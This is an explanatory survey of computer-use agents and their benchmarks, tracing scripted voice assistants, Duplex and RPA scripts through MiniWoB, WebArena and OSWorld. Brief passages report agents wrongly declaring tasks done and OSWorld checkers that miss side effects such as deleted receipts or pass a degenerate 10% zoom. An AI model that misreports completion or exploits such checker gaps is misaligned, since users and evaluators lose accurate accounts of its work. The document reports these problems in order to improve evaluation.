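# Computer-use benchmarks for AI agents, and the step from scripted assistants to general control of a personal computer

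## What it means for a program to operate a computer, and how that is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by reading a computer's screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It works in whatever software is installed, as a person would. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and images to produce text in response to its input. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for scoring attempts.

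Programs operated other programs long before these agents existed, and the older methods are still in daily use.

### Three ways for software to act on other software

Take a small job. A file named draft.docx has to become report.docx and go by email to a colleague, Maria.

Scripted automation does this by following steps that a developer fixed in advance. The developer specifies where the file is, its new name, Maria's address and the order of operations. The steps can be direct commands or clicks and keystrokes. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions "robotic process automation" bots, which mimic a user's actions. A script is quick and does the same thing every time. But if someone has moved the file, or an update has moved the Send button, the script stops or clicks on whatever is now in that spot. The assistants that booked restaurant tables in the 2010s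 were limited in a related way, because their makers had chosen the tasks beforehand.

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of commands through which one program can operate another without using the screen. The operating system has a command for renaming files, and a mail service may offer one for sending, with fields for the recipient, the text and the attachment. Two calls to these commands finish the job. A language model can pick the calls and fill in the fields, so no developer needs to have foreseen this particular request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of putting a one-hour meeting in an online calendar. A single call creates it, whereas an agent working through the screen would open the calendar, find the day, fill in the form and click to save. An agent can use only the commands that the software's makers have exposed, so if Maria's company uses a mail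 program with no command for sending, the agent cannot finish the job through APIs.

General use of the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and menus made for people) needs no such command. The agent finds the file in the file manager, right-clicks it, chooses Rename, types the new name and presses Enter. Then it opens the mail program, starts a message, fills in the address, attaches the file and clicks Send. This takes a dozen or more actions, any of which can go wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, identifies the attraction as being able to use old and proprietary software without a custom-built connection. The drawback is a loss of structure, because the effect of a click depends on the window layout, timing, which field is active and whether a notification has just appeared over the button.

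The disadvantage of working through the screen has shrunk. In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues rated agents that used the screen as slower and less reliable than agents that used APIs. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck's *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* tested the same model with both methods on four kinds of task, such as finding a way through a simulated building and marking objects in a video. The two methods scored within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher on two of the four. Aggarwal and Welleck had built the four programs themselves, with a control for each operation the agent needed, so the comparison probably favored the screen more than a test on a cluttered office desktop would. They compared only success, and expect that speed and cost may still differ.

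A script and an agent can press the same keys, but a script follows steps fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it works. OpenAI publishes an exercise for developers that isolates this difference, using a small Linux desktop with a text editor open. In the first run, a program with no model uses fixed actions to select the editor's text, type a note about a delivery and save it. In the second run, a model chooses the actions. After each run, separate code reads the saved file and confirms that it holds the note, so on that one desktop the two are indistinguishable by result. The exercise also blocks any input other than the note, Select All and Save, so the model can't depart from the script's few actions. An agent with the full range of clicks and keys could try to close an unexpected dialog box, whereas a fixed script would go on to its next step.

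### The cycle of observing and acting

An agent that works through the screen observes, chooses an action, acts, and observes again. Aggarwal and Welleck write this in two lines. Let q be the task, oₜ the observation at step t, and hₜ the history so far, that is, every observation and action up to that point. The agent, π, draws its next action from the task and the history:

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

The software, S, is in some state sₜ. It carries out the action and returns a new state and a new observation:

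(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

The wavy sign means that the model samples one action from a range of more and less likely ones, so two attempts at the same task can differ. The state, s, is everything that is true of the computer, including files in closed folders and settings in unopened menus, while the observation, o, is only the part that reaches the agent. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely used desktop benchmark, therefore treats computer use as a "partially observable Markov decision process", the standard mathematical term for a problem in which one must act step after step without seeing everything.

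In the file job, the first observation is a picture of the desktop. The agent opens the folder, and the next picture shows its contents. After the agent types the new name and presses Enter, the next picture should show report.docx. If it instead shows a warning that a file with that name already exists, the agent can respond, whereas a script can respond only if its developer anticipated the warning.

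Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes a loop in which the model operates a computer indirectly. The model replies with a request, such as a left click at the point 512 across and 742 down. The developer's program performs the click on an isolated computer and sends back the result, and the model replies again. The loop ends when it reaches a cap or when a reply contains no further request. One reply can request several actions, such as clicking, typing, and taking a screenshot. The program must run them in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones.

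The weak point of the cycle is checking whether an action worked. Anthropic warns developers that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. A check can also mislead if it comes too soon. In *cua-speedrun*, a study of how fast agents work, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) sped up the link between agent and desktop until screenshots came back almost at once. In one run, an agent opened a Save As window but received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It needed another screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, to see that its action had worked.

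### What an agent can see and do

The simplest observation is a screenshot. It works for anything a person could look at, but the agent must find each button in the picture and aim at it.

Many agents also read a text description of the screen. For a desktop program this is the accessibility tree, which was designed for screen readers used by blind people. For a web page it can be the DOM (document object model), the browser's structured record of the page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* shows the accessibility tree of a simple page as an agent receives it. The tree lists elements such as a link labelled "Getting started", a text box labelled "Search docs" and a button labelled "Search", each with a reference number. The agent can then ask to click element 2 without locating it in a screenshot. The reference still works if the layout shifts, but it expires when the page changes substantially.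 Some content, such as a drawing surface, a video or a remote desktop shown inside the browser, has no useful entry, so the agent goes back to screenshots and coordinates.

Cost also affects the choice, because providers charge by the token, the small unit of text or image that a model processes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises using text from the DOM to summarise an encyclopedia article, but screenshots to shop for a laptop case, because the full DOM of a shop's page is very long. However, a filtered tree that lists only the buttons, links and fields often costs less than a screenshot.

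Most of the actions are things a person does with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 commands, including several kinds of click, as well as drag, scroll, type, press a key and wait. A few, such as zooming in on small text, are only for observing. OpenAI's equivalent has nine commands. Both tools specify where to click using pixel coordinates on the screenshot.

An agent may also write code. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs that move the mouse and type, so that one reply can include a loop or a condition. Such code still works through the graphical interface, but code run on the command line can bypass it. One line can rename draft.docx without opening a file manager. The difference hardly matters to a user, but it matters a good deal to someone testing how well an agent handles a screen, so test designers have to decide which methods to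 allow. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, for instance, instructed one coding agent to reach the test desktop only through the mouse, keyboard and screenshot interface they supplied.

### The parts of a benchmark task

Aggarwal and colleagues define a computer-use task as four things:

x = (E, s⁰, p, V)

Each task has an environment E, a starting state s⁰, an instruction p in ordinary language, and a checker V, which the paper calls a verifier. An attempt produces a record τ of observations and actions and leaves the computer in a final state sᵀ. The checker uses both to compute the score, r = V(τ, sᵀ). A benchmark is a set of such tasks, B = {x₁, …, x_N}.

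For the file job, the environment could be a Linux desktop with a file manager and a mail program. It would normally run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which keeps mistakes away from anything valuable and lets the testers quickly restore a saved condition. The starting state puts draft.docx in a particular folder and leaves the outbox empty. The starting state matters because an attempt that did nothing could pass if the work were already done. OpenAI's delivery-note exercise therefore does not start the model's run if the note is already on the disk. Xie and colleagues also start many tasks with files and programs already open, since people tend to want help partway through their work.

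The checker is the program that inspects the computer after an attempt and decides whether the agent did the task. Here it would look for report.docx in the folder and for a sent message with Maria's address and the right attachment. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, examined failed attempts by several small models and found that a sizable share ended with the model wrongly declaring the task done.

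Most desktop benchmarks check each task with code written for it. Some have another language model judge a record of the attempt, which suits work with no single right answer but introduces that model's own errors. A checker can also fail a solution its author didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test, conducted in conversation rather than on a screen, that marked its model Opus 4.5 as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

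The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies screenshots, carries out the model's actions and limits steps and tokens. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model and its harness together, and the evidence favours that view, because a score reported under a model's name also depends on the harness. When Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues sent 94 test inputs to a desktop by a common method, 11 failed to arrive correctly; a typed "<" came out as ">". One harness scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. The choice of harness affects results even without such faults. On the same 50 desktop tasks, with the model GPT-5.6 Luna set to reason briefly, one harness scored 61.8% and another 75.6%. The order reversed when the model was allowed more reasoning.

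The step budget is the largest number of turns an agent may take before the harness ends the attempt. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 in their 2024 experiments, while some of the runs in *cua-speedrun* allowed 500. These figures are not directly comparable, because a turn in the newer runs can contain several actions. A large budget helps an agent that is making slow progress more than one that is stuck, and many agents do get stuck. For one small model, Wei and colleagues found that failed attempts took on average 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones and often repeated the same actions.

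An agent's binary completion score on a benchmark is the share of tasks in which it met every requirement. Its partial score is the average, across tasks, of the weighted share of checkpoints it met, which gives credit for unfinished work.

The partial score and the binary completion rate can differ widely. Suppose an agent attempts ten jobs like the one above, each with equal weight on the renaming and the email, and every time renames the file but fails to send it. Its partial score is 50% and its binary completion rate is zero. The partial score helps a researcher who wants to know whether a new model has improved, but Maria has not received the file in any of the ten attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) records that OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, reports both figures, and a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

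These definitions don't settle what the published scores measure, since each score depends on the tasks, checker, harness and budget as well as the model. They also don't settle what separates a scripted assistant, which does the tasks its makers prepared, from an agent to which a person could give control of a computer.

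## 2011 to 2022: assistants that booked tables and scripts that clicked buttons

Between 2011 and 2022, people could ask voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and the Google Assistant to carry out tasks, while companies automated a good deal of office work with scripts that clicked through programs made for people. Both kinds of software could do only what a developer had prepared.

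The assistants could set timers and play music as well as book tables. The Siri that Apple (2011) launched on the iPhone 4S could make calls, send messages and email, schedule meetings, take notes and give directions. Alexa came with timers and alarms, according to Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills*, and outside developers could add other abilities. But somebody had to build each of the assistants' abilities by hand.

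### How an assistant handled a request

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the system Amazon built to let developers add abilities, called skills, to Alexa. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text. Language software then chose an "intent", an action the skill could perform, from a fixed list and filled in its "slots", which held the details. Kumar and colleagues compare the intent to a function and the slots to its parameters. Alexa sent the intent and slots to the developer's own program, which did the work, often by calling a partner company's API.

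The developer wrote the list of intents beforehand. Amazon's developer guide *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* shows how to do this for a trip planner. The developer creates an intent called PlanMyTrip, types in phrases that customers might use, such as "i want to travel from seattle to portland next friday", and marks the words that will vary as slots, with names like fromCity and travelDate. Each slot has a type, either a ready-made one for dates or cities or a list that the developer supplies.

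Suppose a restaurant skill built this way has an intent called BookTable, with the sample phrase "a table for {partySize} at {time} on {date}". On Monday, June 4, 2018, a customer says, "A table for four at seven on Friday." The software chooses BookTable and fills its slots:

| Slot | Words spoken | Value |
|---|---|---|
| partySize | "four" | 4 |
| time | "seven" | 19:00 |
| date | "Friday" | 2018-06-08 |
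| restaurant | none | empty |

Some of this takes interpretation. The date depends on the day of the request, and "seven" means the evening only because the developer has written a rule for dinner bookings. The restaurant slot is empty, so if the developer has marked it as required, the assistant asks which restaurant the customer wants. Kumar and colleagues give a similar case, in which a customer asks for a cab and Alexa asks for the destination, then checks that "Portland" means the one in Oregon. When the customer names a restaurant, say the Harbor Grill, the developer's program sends the booking service a single command:

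book(restaurant = "Harbor Grill", partySize = 4, date = 2018-06-08, time = 19:00)

The service confirms or refuses the booking, and the assistant reads out the answer. An agent that works through the screen, such as OpenAI's later Operator, would instead fill in the form on a booking website.

Customers did not have to repeat the developer's exact words. Alexa used one recognizer that guaranteed a match for every phrase the developer had written, and a second, statistical one for other phrases. The second might recognize "can you get four of us in at seven on Friday" as a request for BookTable. Machine learning therefore let customers phrase requests in more ways, but it did not add to what the skill could do.

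Amazon kept the format this simple partly because its speech and language models were changing quickly. Since only intents and slots passed between Alexa and the developer's program, Amazon could replace a model without breaking anyone's skill. The format also gave developers predictable behavior, which Kumar and colleagues list among the aims of the design.

### A request that no intent covers

The customer now adds, "Move it if my flight is late, and tell the others." A human assistant could do this after asking a question or two, but the restaurant skill can't.

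The developer could handle "Move it" by writing a ChangeBooking intent and having the program remember the last reservation. "If my flight is late" is harder, because an intent describes something to do now and has no place for a condition that a program must check on Friday afternoon. The skill also has no flight number and no connection to an airline. As for "the others", the partySize slot holds only the number 4, not the names of the three friends. Even with the names, the skill could not use Alexa's own messaging, because an open skill cut the customer off from Alexa's built-in abilities until it closed. Amazon chose this restriction so that no outside developer could spoil the rest of the product.

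The customer might not hear that the request had failed. Jeffress (2018) explains in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* that Alexa would try to match whatever a customer said to one of the open skill's intents, and a bad match could produce an unexpected response. Here the nearest match might be BookTable, and the assistant would ask how many people were coming. Jeffress was introducing Amazon's remedy, an intent reserved for requests that fit none of the others. With it, the skill can explain what it does and suggest something the customer could say, but the request still fails and the table stays booked for seven.

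A developer could build the missing ability with an intent called something like MoveBookingIfFlightLate, slots for the flight, the new time and the friends' names, and connections to a flight tracker and a messaging service. But this would not help a customer who wanted to cancel a booking if the babysitter was ill. An assistant that supported 20 kinds of event and 30 kinds of action would have 600 possible pairs of event and action, without counting requests to notify other people as well.

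Services such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") let users link any trigger on one menu to any action on another, so developers didn't have to program each combination separately. But developers still had to build each trigger and action, and users had to set up the links themselves, which is much more work than speaking a request.

### Booking a table with Siri and Alexa

Siri could book restaurant tables before Apple bought it. It was released as an independent iPhone app on February 4, 2010, and news of Apple's purchase came out on April 28, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). A week before the release, Siri co-founder Tom Gruber played a demonstration at a conference. In *Big Think Small Screen* (Gruber, 2010), he asked for a table for two the next evening at Il Fornaio, a restaurant in San Jose, and the app offered a reservation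 he could accept with one click.

Gruber told the audience that the app's combinations of services were not hardwired. To find a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, the software worked out which services could help, queried them, identified which entries in different databases were the same restaurant, and merged the answers. This was more flexible than a fixed script, but it was possible only because the company had given the app models of particular activities, such as eating out or going to a movie. *Intelligent UI*, a later account on Gruber's website, refers to "a large but bounded set of domains".

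Boulton (2010) reported in *Siri Is a Serious Virtual Assistant for Your iPhone* that those domains used 35 to 40 web services at launch. Siri's chief executive, Dag Kittlaus, showed Boulton a restaurant request that left out the number of people. The app asked how many seats he needed, Kittlaus replied "Two", and it booked the table through OpenTable, an online reservation company. Siri was using the same slot-filling method as in the Alexa example, but several years earlier.

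Apple then built Siri into the iPhone 4S, which it announced on October 4, 2011, but this version could not book tables. HowStuffWorks' *What is Siri?* explains that it could reach far fewer outside services than the original app, and that dinner reservations returned only with iOS 6. Apple (2012) announced their return on June 11, 2012, and released the software on September 19. For almost a year, Siri was better connected to the phone's own features than the original app had been but could not book a table, because that ability depended on someone maintaining a connection to an outside service.

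Skift's *Siri with OpenTable in iOS 6* (2012) describes a disappointing test of the restored feature. Siri found an Indian restaurant called Red Pepper, but when the reporter asked for a table for two there at seven, it answered that none of the restaurants it had found would let it make a reservation, and suggested calling them. It did remember the time and party size when the reporter asked for steak instead. The reporter eventually booked a table at a French restaurant by tapping its listing, choosing a time and confirming in OpenTable's app. HuffPost noted that the 2010 Siri app had reserved tables without making the user open another app. Apple kept building on the Siri name, and in June 2026 it introduced what it called "an entirely new version", with awareness of what is on the screen (Apple, 2026).

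Amazon handed much of the work of building Alexa's features to other people. Teams inside the company wanted far more voice features than Alexa's language specialists could supply, so Amazon made tools that let engineers add features without the specialists' help, and then opened those tools to everyone. Kumar and colleagues counted more than 25,000 Alexa skills by November 2017, with hundreds more added each week.

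One of these skills came from OpenTable (2017), which in June 2017 announced an updated version for the Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen. It could reserve tables at thousands of restaurants in the United States. The customer had to say "Alexa, ask OpenTable to make me a reservation", and so had to know which company's skill to ask for. Amazon also defined a few standard tasks that one skill could request from another. Its reference for developers lists OpenTable as the provider for booking a table and Uber as the provider for booking a ride, and each task has its own fixed format. Skills could cooperate only on the tasks Amazon had specified, so none of the 25,000 available skills could handle a request that fell between two of them.

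### The people behind Facebook M and Google Duplex

Facebook tried a different way around the fixed list. In 2015 it began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that accepted free-text requests on almost any subject. Software answered what it could, and Facebook's contractors handled the rest, including phoning businesses. Facebook never offered M to most of its users, which would have required a very large staff, and closed it in January 2018.

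Four months later Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons in a lifelike voice to make bookings. Because it used the telephone, Duplex needed no API at the other end and could book at places without online reservations. It resembled later screen-using agents in working through something designed for people.

Duplex still worked only in "closed domains", meaning subjects narrow enough to explore extensively. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), Google's own account, calls this restriction one of the key research insights. In one of its examples, a restaurant employee says "OK for 4", which can mean four o'clock or four people. Someone who has studied many booking calls can list the likely meanings and learn which earlier sentences show which one is meant. Nobody could do the same for conversation in general, and Leviathan and Matias state that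 Duplex could not hold a general conversation.

Booking by phone instead of through an API widened the choice of restaurants, but Google still had to train the part of Duplex that interpreted speech separately for each task. All the tasks drew on a shared collection of anonymized phone conversations. To add a new kind of call, Google had experienced operators monitor Duplex as it phoned real businesses and correct it during the call, until it did well enough to work alone. The finished system could recognize some calls it couldn't complete, such as an unusually complicated appointment, and signal a human operator to take over.

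Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human help. A year later, Google told The New York Times that people placed about 25% of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of those the automated system began (*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, 2019). Since 15% of the remaining three-quarters is about 11% of all calls, people took part in roughly 36% of calls, and Duplex handled the other 64% alone. That is a majority, as Google had claimed, but a smaller one than the 2018 demonstration had led people to expect.

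The newspaper concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans", a stronger claim than those figures support. Its reporters made four successful bookings through Duplex, and human callers handled three of them. If each booking independently had a 25% chance of going to a human caller, three or more out of four would do so only about 5% of the time. But the bookings were hardly independent, because two were at the same Tibetan restaurant, and Google suggested that it might have lacked evidence that the restaurant took reservations. Four bookings are too few to disprove Google's count of all its calls, though no one outside the company had checked that count.

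Google told Android Authority (2019) that it checked whether the name on a reservation looked like a prank, whether the phone number was foreign and whether the restaurant was in a hotel, and passed doubtful cases to a person. These checks took place before anyone spoke, so the 25% reflects Google's caution toward businesses at least as much as its software's limits. The 15% is a better indication of how often Duplex couldn't handle a conversation. In the one fully automated booking that the reporters obtained, the restaurant's manager repeatedly asked for the date and party size, then asked whether there would be children. Duplex repeated the details and, when asked about children, said it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

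### Duplex on the Web

In May 2019 Google's chief executive, Pichai, announced Duplex on the Web, which would enter a user's details, move through a booking site and complete the purchase, beginning with "two specific tasks: booking rental cars and movie tickets" (Pichai, 2019, *At I/O '19*). PhocusWire reported that Pichai also said at the event that the car-rental demonstration was not a custom integration and required nothing from the rental company. By November the movie feature worked with more than 70 cinemas and ticketing services (Ritter, 2019, *Buy movie tickets with the Google Assistant on Chrome*).

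Google's Duplex on the web operated pages made for people, years before general agents did. Over the next three years Google added more tasks, each as a separate feature, and users could not have Duplex do anything else on the same sites. 9to5Google's *Google focusing Duplex on voice calls, shuts down web version* lists shopping checkouts, food orders, flight check-in, password changes and a search for discount codes.

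Duplex on the Web may have required no work from the rental company, but it required plenty from Google. *Google shuts down Duplex on the Web* (Wiggers, 2022) describes a crawler that visited sites repeatedly so that Google could retrain its models on each site's layout and how it worked. Site owners could block the crawler, and the service covered only a limited number of sites.

Google ended Duplex on the Web and retired its crawler in December 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Google shut down Duplex on the Web*. The company cited feedback from users and developers and said it would focus on phone calls. Wiggers suggests that crawling costs, some brands' unease about having Google between them and their customers, and cuts to Google Assistant may all have contributed. Google confirmed none of these reasons, so the closure is weak evidence that the method could not have worked. It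 does show that Google, with more computing power than almost anyone, did not think the service worth continuing.

### Scripts that clicked buttons

Offices had been dealing with changing pages for years. Many large companies depend on old programs, or on other companies' websites, that offer no API. Robotic process automation (RPA), sold by firms such as UiPath and Blue Prism, uses scripts called "robots" to operate these programs and sites through their ordinary windows and buttons.

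A company might receive 200 invoices a day and have to enter each one on a customer's website. To automate the job, an employee turns on a recorder and enters one invoice. The recorder saves a list of steps: open the page, type the invoice number, type the amount, click Submit. A developer then replaces the recorded number and amount with variables that take their values from a spreadsheet, and adds a loop that repeats the steps for each row. The developer also decides how to handle errors, such as by sending an invoice with no amount to a member of staff.

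The script has to find the Submit button every time. The crudest method is to store its position on the screen, which fails as soon as the window moves. RPA tools normally store a selector instead, a short description of the button taken from the page's DOM or, in a desktop program, from information like that in the accessibility tree. In simplified form, a selector might be:

window = "Supplier Portal", type = button, id = "btnSubmit", text = "Submit"

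When the script reaches this step, the RPA software searches the window for an element with all of these properties and clicks it. If the element is not there yet, the software waits for a set time and then reports an error.

One weekend the website's owner redesigns the page. If the redesign only moves the Submit button from the left side to the right, the script still works, because the selector doesn't depend on position. Suppose it also renames the button "Send for approval" and changes its internal id to "send-invoice". A person would hardly notice, but the script finds no match, waits, and stops at the first invoice. On Monday morning all 200 invoices are still in the spreadsheet, and a developer has to point the script at the new button, test it and put it back into service.

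A less carefully written selector can do more damage. The old page had two buttons, Cancel and Submit, and the developer might have identified Submit only as "second button in the form". The redesign puts a new button, Save draft, between them, so the script clicks that instead and moves on to the next row. Unless the developer included a step that looks for a confirmation number, the script will save 200 drafts and report them all as successes.

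The redesign may also change the task. If the new form requires a cost center for each invoice, even a perfect selector won't fix the script, because no step enters a cost center and someone at the company has to decide the right values.

Developers can make scripts sturdier by leaving out the parts of a selector that often change, giving several selectors for the same button, locating a field by the label beside it, or searching for a picture of the button. Each method handles a kind of change that the developer expected. Similarly, extra sample phrases in an Alexa skill let a customer ask for a table in more ways, but they don't enable the skill to move the reservation when a flight is late.

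### Why companies still use scripts

For the right job, few alternatives match a script's speed and consistency. Each additional invoice costs almost nothing because the script makes no calls to a language model. An auditor can read every step before the script touches an account and compare the log with the approved procedure afterwards. A bank or a payroll department may care more about this than about flexibility. A stopped script is also fairly easy to notice and repair, if the developer has added checks that stop it in cases like the 200 drafts.

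Whether a script is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the task is repeated. If each of the 200 invoices would take an employee three minutes, the script saves ten hours of work a day, or about 2,500 hours over 250 working days. If the website changes twice a year and each repair takes a developer two days, repairs take only about 32 hours a year.

Scripting a ten-minute monthly job, such as collecting figures from three websites for a report, would save two hours a year. Fixing the script after the first redesign of any of the sites would take longer than that. Office work includes many jobs like this, and people mostly kept doing them by hand during the RPA years.

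## 2017 to 2024: the first tests of agents that use a screen, a mouse and a keyboard

To take over occasional office jobs, a program would have to work out the steps itself, on pages nobody had prepared it for. Researchers began testing this ability while Amazon and Google were still adding features to their assistants one at a time. Between 2017 and 2024, the tests grew from toy web pages to a whole desktop computer. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested then, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

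### MiniWoB: one small page, one goal

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks using low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known part is MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages, each with a single goal. On one page, the agent might have to click a particular button, and on another, select a date from a calendar. Each page came with a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded, so agents could practice on it repeatedly. Shi and colleagues trained their agents by having them copy recorded human actions and by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. The trained agents could complete a range of the tasks.

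A page this small leaves out most of what makes computer use hard, such as finding the right page, remembering something from another tab or recovering from a mistake made ten steps earlier. An agent that has practiced on one page thousands of times may also have learned little that helps on other pages.

World of Bits also included copies of real websites, which Shi and colleagues made by recording web traffic and playing it back offline. The copies looked realistic, but unlike the benchmark's toy pages, they did not respond to every click, because an agent could reach only the pages that someone had visited during the recording.

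### WebArena: working websites on the testers' own machines

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided this choice by running complete websites themselves. They identified the four most common kinds of site in about 200 examples from their own browser histories, and used open-source software to build a working version of each: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing program code, and the management system of an online store. They filled the sites with data from real ones and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Live websites change from week to week and often block automated visitors, but the WebArena sites did neither, and the testers could reset them to the same starting state.

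The benchmark has 812 tasks, which the team made from 241 templates by changing details such as names and places. In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to look up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, find them on the map, plan an efficient route between them and write the route into a file on the code-sharing site.

Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, which penalized agents for taking a different but equally good route. WebArena checks the result instead. If the task is a question, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the question, the agent's answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning as the reference, as judged by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model.

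If the task is to change something, a program inspects the website. For example, one task is to post a question on the forum about whether a person needs a car in New York. The checker finds the newest post, confirms from its address that it is in the New York section, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. It accepts the post however the agent created it, but it would also accept a post that was nonsense apart from those words.

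A few tasks are impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop that doesn't publish one, and the correct response is to say so. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if it thought a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result in the paper.

Zhou and colleagues had five computer science graduate students attempt 170 tasks, each from a different template. The students completed 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone, such as giving a travel distance when the question asked for a travel time.

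GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 task templates, and GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of them. For instance, it could copy one named code project to the user's account, but copying all of a company's projects required repeating the same steps many more times.

The 64-point gap between GPT-4 and the students is too large for the details of the test to explain. But WebArena showed little about whether a model could use a screen, because GPT-4 received the page's accessibility tree instead of an image. Every element in the tree had a number, and GPT-4 replied with commands such as "click [1582]". The tasks also took place entirely in a browser, so no agent had to save a file, edit a spreadsheet in a desktop program or move information from one program to another.

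### OSWorld: a whole desktop

The original OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, covers all of this. Its 369 tasks run in a virtual machine on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The agent works with real programs: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC video player, the GIMP image editor, the VS Code code editor, and LibreOffice, a free counterpart to Microsoft Office. Windows would have caused licensing problems, and Xie and colleagues ruled out macOS because Apple doesn't permit its use on other companies' machines.

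Nine computer science students, all of whom co-wrote the paper, spent about 1,800 hours making the tasks. They took many from help forums, tutorials and video tips, and kept some of the informal wording. In one task, a user who has closed a panel in the slide editor writes "idk how to get it back please help". Another 84 tasks came from older benchmarks.

Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 101 (27.4%) involve more than one program. An agent might have to make an animated GIF from a video clip using VLC and GIMP, or copy a table from an invoice in Google Drive into a spreadsheet. The team found few examples of such work online and had to devise many of the tasks themselves. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive, which has been hard to set up. The benchmark's website now lets testers leave them out, so some published scores are based on 361 tasks.

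Most of the tasks are short. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed a later version of the benchmark, a typical task takes six actions, such as clicks, text entries and keyboard commands, and only about 12% take more than 20.

### One task from instruction to checker

In one of the tasks that Xie and colleagues describe in detail, a user wants to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent expenses, using receipts in a folder. A configuration file holds everything the test needs. In simplified form, it reads:

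- Set up: download my_bookkeeping.xlsx and the receipt images, then open my_bookkeeping.xlsx
- Result: my_bookkeeping.xlsx, from the virtual machine
- Expected: my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx, from online storage
- Check: compare_table(result, expected, rules)

Before the attempt, the test software restores the virtual machine from a saved snapshot. It then downloads the files to the desktop and opens the spreadsheet. A separate snapshot for each task would have taken up gigabytes, so OSWorld starts from a shared one and then makes the changes the task needs.

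The agent then has to open the picture of each receipt, read the amount and type it into the correct row and column. It issues a special command, DONE, to signal that the job is finished.

The checker now brings the spreadsheet window to the front and copies the file out of the virtual machine. It also fetches the "gold" file, a correctly completed version prepared by the task's author, and compares the two. The rules list which cells must agree, starting with A1 to A8, and their label, "sheet_fuzzy", indicates that the match need not be exact. The agent gets 1 if the sheets agree and 0 otherwise. The checker can award a fraction for some other tasks, so an OSWorld score is close to the share of tasks completed, but not exactly the same.

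Comparing spreadsheets would not work for most other tasks, so Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions. If the task is to remove Amazon's cookies (small files that websites use to recognize visitors), the checker searches the browser's cookie store for any that belong to amazon.com. If the task is to add certain people to an unsent email, it reads the addresses in the "To" field from the accessibility tree. When the right answer changes over time, such as a scientific paper's citation count, the checker looks up the current value online. Writing and testing the checker for one task took about two hours.

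Even with this effort, some checkers were wrong. Epoch AI describes a task in which the user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the checker tests only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Another task is to find rental cars for certain dates, but its checker also requires a pick-up time of noon, which is not in the instruction. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of tasks had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks.

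The checkers inspect little beyond what the instruction asked for, a limitation that matters more to anyone considering giving an agent control of their computer. An agent that filled in the bookkeeping sheet correctly and then deleted the receipts would still score 1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they found no efficient way to detect such side effects.

### What the agent could see and do

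OSWorld lets an agent do almost anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. Zhou and colleagues had limited agents to a browser's usual actions, but an OSWorld agent can also right-click, drag, or hold down the Ctrl key while selecting several files. The model writes each action as a line of Python code, such as click(300, 540), and may put several lines in one turn. Three other commands let it wait, declare the task finished, or declare it impossible. Declaring the task impossible is the correct response in 30 tasks that involve features the software doesn't have.

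Xie and colleagues tested the models with four kinds of observation:

- a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels
- the accessibility tree as text
- both together
- a screenshot with a numbered box around each button and field, plus a text list of the boxes, a method called Set-of-Marks

The full accessibility tree usually had more than a million tokens, far too many for the models of the time. The testers removed invisible and irrelevant elements, and about 6,000 tokens were then enough for 90% of screens.

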